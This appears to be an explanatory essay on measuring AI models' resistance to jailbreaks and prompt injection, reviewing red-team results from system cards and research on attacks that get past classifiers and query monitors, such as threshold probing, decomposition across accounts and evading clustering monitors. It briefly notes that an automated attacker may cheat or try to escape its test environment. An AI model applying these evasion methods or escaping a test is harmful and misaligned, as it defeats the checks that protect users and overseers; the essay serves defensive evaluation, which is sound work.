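| Cyberattacks in a sealed environment | Anthropic's own attacker model | Yes | 400 calls per task | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Exploits for known software flaws | People at Trajectory Labs | Yes | 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| Cyber requests | People and programs at 10a Labs | Not stated | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable as a weapon |
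| Harmful and dual-use questions | Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan | Not stated | Not stated | Useful answers to 2 of 200 |
| Injections into several kinds of agent | Saved attacks from competitions | No | 15 attacks | 1.0% chance that any works |
| Injections into coding agents | Shade, newer version | Trained on earlier Claude models | 200 attempts per scenario | 38 of 40 scenarios, or 36 with probes |
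| Injections into agents that operate a computer | Shade | Trained on the same scenarios | 200 attempts per scenario | 2 of 14 scenarios, with or without probes |
| Injections into browser agents | Saved attacks found on Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 10 attempts per scenario | 10 of 110 scenarios, or none with auto mode |

### An attacker that can rewind

Anthropic's attacker is a language model without safety training, so it doesn't refuse to attack. Anthropic instructs it to imitate a human red teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) and gives it a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files or copying data out of a network. The attacker can call the target up to 400 times. It finds out when a safeguard has blocked a request, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach, much like the attack by Novikova and colleagues that deletes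 its failures. Software then checks whether the attacker achieved its goal.

This is a demanding test, but a success is hard to interpret. The attacker is a capable model and may do part of the task itself, so measuring the target's contribution would require running the same attacker without the target and comparing the results. The attacker may also cheat. For this release, Anthropic added a monitor for attempts to escape the test environment and a newer grader to catch false successes.

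### When does a break count?

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks in four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was a permitted use of the model. In the other ten, every request complied with Anthropic's policy when read by itself. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with critical steps supplied by a second, less capable model.

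These four don't count as successes under the stated test, because Fable 5.1 didn't write a working exploit from start to finish. They do count if the question is whether the testers ended up with working exploits, and a real attacker can also use two models. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. If that is right, Fable 5.1 added little. Trajectory Labs could check by giving another group of testers only the weaker model for the same number of hours.

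Anthropic has also drafted a scale for how severe a jailbreak is. It considers how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond what they could already do, how many different harmful tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. A jailbreak that is severe on all four measures would be critical. Anthropic has found no evidence of one for Fable 5.1, but that doesn't rule out narrower jailbreaks. An attack success rate, by contrast, counts trivial and serious jailbreaks equally.

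Outsiders and developers don't always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported. Publishing the number of candidate breaks and the reasons for rejecting them, as Anthropic did for Trajectory Labs, at least lets readers apply a different standard.

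The other outside tests found even less. Shade got useful answers to two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. If the harmful questions are a fair sample, the 95% upper bound on Shade's success rate for such questions is about 3%. In 24 scenarios with vulnerable code, Shade got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws, which the policy permits, but not to produce a working exploit.

Rando and colleagues argued in early 2025 that people still make better attackers than programs. The evidence above doesn't settle the question, because the people and programs that attacked Fable 5.1 mostly had different tasks.

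### Saved attacks from competitions

Gray Swan built its prompt-injection benchmark from public competitions, together with model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The benchmark grew out of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. The version used for Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that were chosen because they worked on many different models. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, for example by destroying data or sending money.

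The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds when the attacker tries 1, 10 or 15 of them. The Claude models ran without probes.

| Target | 1 attack | 10 attacks | 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% with 15 attacks, and most others were between 24% and 53%. These comparisons are approximate because Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through public services, which may have had additional safeguards.

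Anthropic leaves out models that people had attacked in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the rest. This avoids the bias that Jain and colleagues found when they replayed attacks on the models those attacks were written for. But every model in the comparison therefore faced attacks written for other models. The benchmark can show which models better resist known attacks, and is much less informative about what happens when someone targets Fable 5.1 specifically.

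### A stronger attacker changes the ranking

For coding agents, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks. Both versions had 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. All four target models could reason before answering.

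| Target | Older attacker, no probes | Newer attacker, no probes | Newer attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3%, 31 of 40 | 56.9%, 38 of 40 | 12.8%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7%, 31 of 40 | 86.9%, 40 of 40 | 34.1%, 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7%, 27 of 40 | 90.9%, 40 of 40 | 18.2%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.5%, 36 of 40 | 15.8%, 35 of 40 |

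Attacks on Opus 5 had the second-lowest success rate with the older attacker and the highest with the newer one. The scenarios and the number of attempts were the same, so a developer who had only the older attacker would have misjudged which of these models were safer. Sonnet 5 did best against both attackers, but the newer one succeeded against it in 36 scenarios, compared with seven for the older one.

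The probes look very good when success is measured per attempt, but nearly useless when it is measured per scenario. On Fable 5.1 they cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, yet the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without them. If all scenarios were equally hard, the attacker would need about eight attempts per success with the probes and about two without them. The probes therefore give real protection against someone who gets one attempt, but not against someone who can make 200.

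Anthropic calls this threat model highly permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the exact scenario and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. But the test is easier for the target in one respect, because Shade was trained on earlier Claude models and ran without further training on the new ones. Whether an attacker has trained on its target can matter a great deal, as Park and colleagues found with gpt-oss-20b.

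### Attacks that reached a different model

In Fable 5.1's test against the newer attacker, the cyber classifier, a safeguard against misuse by users, sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, which was easier to hijack. Every successful attack came from one of those requests, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The zero is encouraging, but it isn't a success rate for Fable 5.1 on its own. The classifier decided which requests Fable received, and it may have diverted the most effective attacks. A fair measurement would give Fable 5.1 all the attacks with the fallback switched off. For the user, of course, the combined rate of 56.9% is the relevant one, because the damage is the same whichever model carries out the instruction. (That figure is without probes. With them it is 12.8%.)

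The fallback also allows an unusually direct comparison of saved and trained attacks. On the competition benchmark, the fallback models followed a planted instruction in one of 1,653 runs. In the coding test with the newer attacker, Opus 4.8 did so almost nine times in ten, judging by the published totals. The scenarios differed, and Shade may have trained on Opus 4.8 or a close relative. Still, testing only with saved attacks would have made the fallback look extremely robust. Anthropic reports that fallbacks did not make the system less robust on the competition benchmark.

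Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on, a change it made for security reasons as its models became more capable. This brings the test closer to the product people use, but it may make it harder to test the model separately from its safeguards and find which part failed.

Computer-use agents had far fewer failures. Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 against Opus 5, too small a difference to rank them. The test had only 14 scenarios, so it covers few of the things such an agent might do.

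The browser test is static: Anthropic takes attacks that professional red teamers found on Opus 4.7 and applies them to newer models. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, 21 of them through a fallback model. With auto mode on, none succeeded. For saved attacks in similar scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios with a successful attack is about 2.7%. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker who knows about auto mode and searches for a way past it. Anthropic argues that such an attacker would have to independently defeat two layers, one that checks incoming data and one that checks outgoing actions. The design makes sense, but Carlini and Wagner broke combined defenses by attacking every part at once, and replaying saved attacks can't test for that.

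### Settings can matter as much as the model

Test results depend on the interface and system prompt, even without a determined attacker. Anthropic sends plain harmful requests in seven languages and measures how often the reply is harmless. Through the developer interface, with no system prompt, Fable 5.1 was harmless 94.7% of the time, the lowest rate of five recent Claude models. On the company's chat website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the rate was 99.5%, practically tied for the highest. Harmful replies were more than ten times as common through the developer interface. Anthropic grades these replies strictly, so some of the failures are mild, but an attacker who can choose the interface would still choose that one.

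In a separate test for longer conversations, policy experts write a persona, a goal and a set of tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user who follows them. On election-related topics, Mythos 5.1 behaved appropriately in 90% (±5 percentage points) of conversations without a system prompt, and Opus 5 scored 91%. The simulated user resembles a persistent customer more than a jailbreak agent, because a person chose its tactics in advance.

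Test settings can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Gray Swan discovered that some runs it had labeled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had let the model think, because the default setting had changed. Anthropic published corrected figures. Whether the model thinks can make a large difference. In the computer-use test without probes, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with thinking and 3.57% without it.

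### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI used automated red-teaming to look for *universal* jailbreaks, which work on many requests. It then improved the safeguards around GPT-5.6 to cover more of these jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, it also trained the model itself to refuse more reliably. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

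Astra therefore did not refuse 8.5% of requests, about a fifth of the earlier model's 41%. This is a large improvement, but the figure is a rate per request. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, ten requests would give an attacker a 59% chance of at least one answer. The real risk could be much lower, because some answers might be useless and OpenAI's other safeguards might block them. It could also be higher if the attacker learns from earlier attempts.

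Those other safeguards include classifiers and monitoring after the fact. OpenAI has also worked on using context from several conversations, and it treats accounts it considers higher-risk more conservatively. Most tests let the attacker start over without penalty, so they can't show whether such measures help. To find out, testers would have to let the service keep a record of the attacker across attempts, and count every account it restricts.

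Besides test material generated by programs, OpenAI used difficult requests from real use and from human red teamers. It found that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless requests. Reporting both results is important because a model could avoid every harmful answer by refusing everything. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to its change log that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The caution is about the model's alignment, but it applies equally well to jailbreaks.

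Google DeepMind has published a more fully adaptive test than the ones behind either company's figures above. In this study, by Kurakin and colleagues, the attackers searched directly against the model they were trying to hijack. They succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against the fully defended Gemini 3.6 Flash. That result is not comparable with Anthropic's 36 of 40, because Shade had eight times as many attempts and had already trained on its scenarios.

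### What government testers found

Early measurements by CAISI, part of NIST, are still among the clearest evidence that a test needs new attacks. In January 2025, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, it tested agents built on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo scenarios. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest new attack that testers developed for this model.

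The institute also tested repeated attacks. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, four attempts would have been enough for a 97% chance of at least one success. The smaller rise suggests that the cases differed widely in difficulty, and that retries helped mainly in cases where the attack worked only some of the time.

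## How should a test model the attacker?

Testers choose how many retries the attacker gets, what it can see, what it knows about the defense, what the attacker and the target remember, and what each query costs. All of these choices shape a result like CAISI's.

### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with the *weights* can inspect the model's internal activity and compute gradients. An attacker with *scores* can send inputs and see the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs. An attacker with *text only* can send inputs and read the replies, like an ordinary customer.

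A defense that survives a strong attacker with the model's weights is likely to survive a customer without them, because an attacker can always ignore extra access. Surviving the customer is little evidence that the defense would stop an attacker who has the weights. A successful attack, however, is more worrying when the attacker had less access. Anyone can repeat a jailbreak found with text alone, but one that took gradients to find is a realistic threat only when attackers can get the weights of the target or of a similar model.

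A filter may reveal only whether it blocked a request, with no score to guide an attacker's search. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an automated attack (BPJ) that works despite this limit. It starts with easier targets, chosen to be so close to the filter's threshold that a small improvement in the attack changes the verdict. BPJ broke Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which human attackers had fully broken only once in over 3,700 hours. The average score on a set of harmful biology questions rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some further prompting. Hiding the score made the search long but still affordable, at about $330. It took about 660,000 queries, so a test that stopped after 1,000 would probably have found nothing.

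### What the attacker knows

Testers usually assume the attacker knows the defense's design, because designs appear in papers and employees change jobs. They can learn more by running the same attacker with and without that knowledge, as Nasr and colleagues did against MELON, because the difference in results measures how much the defense relies on secrecy.

An attack's success depends on the attacker's program as well as its model, so naming only the model can leave out much of what determined the result. Jain and colleagues organized a competition in which all 22 attack programs ran on gpt-oss-20b, yet their success rates differed by up to 23.3 percentage points.

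### Feedback and memory

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, measured how much feedback helps an attacker. A *decomposition attack* splits a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers elsewhere. An attacker with a fixed strategy obtained all the pieces 47.2% of the time. The rate rose to 99.4% when the attacker used Thompson sampling to learn from which requests the service allowed or blocked. A tester who used only the fixed attacker would have measured less than half of the adaptive attacker's success rate.

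The controls by Jain and colleagues showed that memory can help either the attacker or the target. The test should give the target whatever memory the real product has and describe that memory accurately to the attacker. If the company also keeps records across conversations, the test should include them.

### Putting a price on queries

Most tests count every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a query the system flags as bad costs an attacker far more than one it lets through, because flags can lead to a suspended account. They write the cost of an attack as

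$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $c_0$ is the basic price of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one. Existing attacks on image classifiers ignored the second term, and the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of their queries.

Attackers can reduce their flagged queries by sending more unflagged ones. Suppose attack A sends 1,000 queries and 500 are flagged, while attack B sends 100,000 and 250 are flagged. B is cheaper only if a flag costs more than 396 times as much as a query. The trade can be much worse. One of the stealthy attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues designed cut flagged queries by less than half but needed at least 350 times as many unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that stealthy attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones,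 which is expensive too. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts so that readers can apply their own prices.

### Monitors that watch a series of queries

Some defenses are designed to raise this price. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed an early one, a monitor that looks for the nearly identical images a search sends. It works in four steps:

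1. Convert each incoming image into a short list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists.
2. Find the 50 most similar images that the same account has sent.
3. If the average distance to those 50 is below a threshold, treat the account as an attacker's and ban it.
4. Set the threshold so that only 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it.

One study of a monitor that bans accounts measured security by the number of accounts an attacker would use up. A standard attack triggered 288 bans before it succeeded. The study's best attack against the monitor disguised each image before sending it and still triggered 97. An attacker could avoid bans by using other queries to flush the account's history, but this would raise the estimated price of one adversarial image from about $20 to $1,500. The monitor cannot detect an attacker who finds the image on a private copy of the model and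 sends it once.

*Blacklight* (2020) pointed out that banning accounts is a weak deterrent if attackers can easily open new ones. Its monitor compares each query with those of all users and rejects it if it is too similar to another. The monitor stopped every standard attack its designers tried.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, noticed that an attacker can learn about the monitor's threshold from each rejection. Their attacks use the first rejections to estimate how different the queries have to be, then search with queries just different enough. Success rose from near zero to almost 100% against the monitors that reject queries, including Blacklight, usually for less than $20 in extra fees. They didn't need the new method against the monitor by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, because more efficient standard attacks succeeded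 with 2 to 21 accounts. However, some of those attacks had an easier goal than the 2019 attacks.

Making the monitor stricter didn't solve the problem. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold, it rejected 0.9% of ordinary images, up from 0.2%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Some harmless users also send similar images all day. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera.

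### The same idea for language models

AISI recommends monitoring groups of queries because a filter that reads one request at a time cannot recognize a search. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues built such a monitor in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026). It groups requests with similar meanings across all users. Once a group has five requests, a second language model reads them together. If it finds an attack, the monitor blocks the whole group from then on.

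On 35 HarmBench goals, the monitor cut the success rate of AISI's attack from 77% to 0% and PAIR's from 80% to 9%. Sabolić and colleagues then adapted both attacks. One version kept the attacker's requests from being grouped together, and the other misled the model that reads the groups. Both versions succeeded on 97% to 100% of goals. Hiding the monitor's exact settings gave little protection. When the attacker had to guess which program the monitor used to compare meanings, AISI's attack still succeeded at least 89% of the time.

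In these figures, a success means the filter let a request through, whether or not a model would have answered it. The attackers also had up to 250,000 queries per goal and unlimited accounts. On a real service that bans users, the accounts might be the main expense. AISI's $330 also excludes the cost of accounts, because AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans. Suppose the service blocks half of the 660,000 queries, bans an account after 100 blocks, and a new account costs $5. The attacker could still search, but would need 3,300 accounts for $16,500, which would raise the total cost to about 50 times AISI's figure.

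How much that burdens an attacker depends mostly on how hard it is to get a new identity. Sun and colleagues prove that if attackers can retry from accounts the service can't link, no monitor that sees only the requests and their visible grouping can both stop decomposition attacks and keep wrongful blocks low. They conclude that a service needs reliable links between accounts, a way to make new accounts harder or more expensive to get, or control over how people use the answers. To link accounts, the company has to keep and search users' past conversations, and *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) raises concerns about privacy, consent and how long the records last.

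### Worst case or plausible attacker?

Researchers disagree about whether making a defense harder to break counts as security. Nasr and colleagues think it does only if breaking the defense would take more computing power than anyone has, as with good encryption.

The best argument for their view is that an attacker's costs don't stay high. Computing gets cheaper, and AI assistants can now read a defense's code and write an attack for it. Attackers can also share the cost. AISI's attack produces *universal* jailbreaks, which work on many questions, so if 1,000 people share one that cost $16,500, each pays $16.50. Another argument is that a tester who is allowed to choose a "plausible" attacker will be tempted to choose one the defense can beat.

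Critics of worst-case testing reply that companies have to choose among imperfect defenses, and a worst-case test can fail all of them. Eykholt and colleagues argue that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a security team, which can then slow the attacker down or investigate. Attackers also need skill. AISI spent months developing its attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The classifiers it broke were meant to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, and they may still do that. A jailbreak that is shared is also easier for the company to discover and block. After AISI reported its attack, Anthropic and OpenAI developed specific measures against it.

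The tester should make the attacker as strong and well informed as possible, because results from an attack that nobody tried hard to improve are weak evidence about the defense. The test should report how many goals the attacker has achieved at each query budget, rather than declare the defense secure or broken. Readers worried about casual misuse can then look at the results for ten queries, and those worried about organized groups can look at the results for a thousand. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise gives every attack it compares an equal query budget, because queries cost money and risk detection.

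### One test in full

Suppose a company wants to choose between two filters, A and B, for its chat service. It first writes down a threat model in which attackers are customers who see only replies and blocks, can open new conversations, and can have their accounts banned. The testers leave the service's monitoring on, let a banned attacker continue from a new account, and count the new accounts.

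The company writes 100 harmful goals across the subjects the filters should cover. For each, it describes what a useful answer would contain. It writes another 30 goals for adjusting the attackers, so that nobody tunes them on the 100 that count. Five attackers then try each filter:

| Attacker | What it receives | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the plain request | Nothing | How often persistence alone works |
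| Sends 1,000 known jailbreaks | Nothing | Protection against copied attacks |
| Search agent | Replies and blocks | Protection when the design is secret |
| Same agent, informed | Also the filter's design and code | Protection when the design is known |
| People, on 20 of the goals | Same as the informed agent | Attacks that the programs miss |

All five also attack the model with no filter, to confirm that they can succeed there.

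The four programs can each make up to 1,000 queries per goal, and the testers decide before the test to record success after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The agent restarts with a fresh idea after 100 queries without progress, but restarting doesn't reset its query count. The testers run each version of the agent three times on every goal and decide in advance to use the first run as the main result. The other two show how much the result depends on luck. An agent that expects to have 1,000 queries may spend the first ten exploring, so its success rate after ten could understate that of an attacker limited to ten.

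The longer a search runs, the more failed replies the automated judge is likely to count as successes, so people make the final decision on the replies it approves. When the judge has approved three replies for a goal, the search pauses, and reviewers who don't know which filter was in use read them. The query count for that goal is the number of queries up to and including the one that produced the first reply they accept. If they reject all three, the search resumes. The reviewers also read a random sample of 300 replies that the judge rejected, to estimate how many successes it missed.

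The informed agent's results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Queries per goal | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 34 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 71 | 6 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 12 | 20 |

Both filters help. The report should also give the number of blocked queries and lost accounts for each success, because 12 successes that took 5,000 accounts are less worrying than 12 that took five accounts.

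### Harmless requests

Testers can't judge a filter from these results unless they also know how much harmless use it blocks. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares several published defenses and finds that their original papers measured only some of the side effects, such as refusals of harmless requests, worse answers and running costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) is more complete, comparing four versions of the classifiers by serious weaknesses found per thousand queries, harmless requests blocked and computation required.

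The monitor that Sabolić and colleagues built blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for the filter alone. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that is 35,000 wrongful blocks instead of 3,500. An attacker can deliberately raise this rate. The researchers raised it by another 5.2 percentage points by sending just 250 queries designed to get ordinary topics blocked.

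*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends reporting how much misuse a monitor catches at a chosen rate of false alarms. In the example, the company adjusts both filters before the attacks begin so that each blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. It sets them using 2,000 ordinary requests and, separately, 2,000 harmless ones on sensitive subjects, such as a student's question about poisons. Sun and colleagues similarly set separate limits for unrelated traffic and for harmless requests that resemble an attacker's. If a filter blocks 10 of 2,000 requests, the 95% interval for its true rate is about 0.3% to 0.9%, which rules out a rate like 3.5%.

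### Do 12 and 20 successes differ?

Filter A let the informed agent achieve 12 goals in 1,000 queries, and B let it achieve 20. With 100 goals each, chance could explain much of the gap. For a measured rate $\hat{p}$ over $n$ goals, the Wilson interval, which Jain and colleagues also use, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

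with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. This gives 7.0% to 19.8% for A and 13.3% to 28.9% for B. The intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't settle the matter, so it is better to look at the difference itself. It is 8 percentage points, with an interval from about −2 to 18. If the filters were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight. On these totals, the test hasn't shown that the filters differ. It hasn't shown that they are equal either, since B could be 18 points worse.

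Because both filters faced the same goals, the company can compare them goal by goal as well as by their totals. Only goals that got past one filter but not the other help show which is better. Suppose 10 goals got past both, 2 got past only A and 10 got past only B. If the filters were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 2 to 10 would occur about 4% of the time, which is fair evidence that A is better. But the same totals could come from 4 goals that got past both, 8 that got past only A and 16 that got past only B. A split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the evidence would be weaker. Testers should therefore publish the result for every goal.

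If the two filters had faced different goals, the company would need about 330 goals per filter to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 12% and 20%. It should also name its main comparison in advance, because with five attackers and four budgets, one comparison may well look convincing by chance.

### Expense, repeatability and training to the test

The four programs would send at most 800,000 queries per filter, counting the agents' repeat runs. At one cent per query, including the attacker and the judge, that costs $8,000, plus the human testers' wages. A company with many models to test may not want to pay this every time, so it can run the known jailbreaks first and drop any filter that does badly. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that such a failure can't be attributed to an unusually clever attacker. Next, the company can run the informed agent once,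 and add the repeat runs only if the result is close enough that they could change the decision.

Repeating the test is harder, because a search agent writes different prompts each time and the hosted model may have changed. If the first team publishes its attacker's code, settings and model versions, a second team can still repeat the procedure and compare its results with the spread of the original three runs. Saved transcripts let others check the judging. Testers can also send the same 200 saved prompts at the start and end of the test. If the answers change by more than chance would explain, the target probably changed during the test.

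The last objection is that developers will train their filters against whatever attacker the test uses. Some of this training is useful, since a filter should stop known attackers. But Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their attacks as a target, and the Claude models ranked in a different order against Gray Swan's newer attacker than against its older one. The company should keep the 100 goals secret and have an outside team build at least one new attacker after the filter is final. If the filter stops the familiar agent but not the new one, its developers have probably trained it to pass the test.
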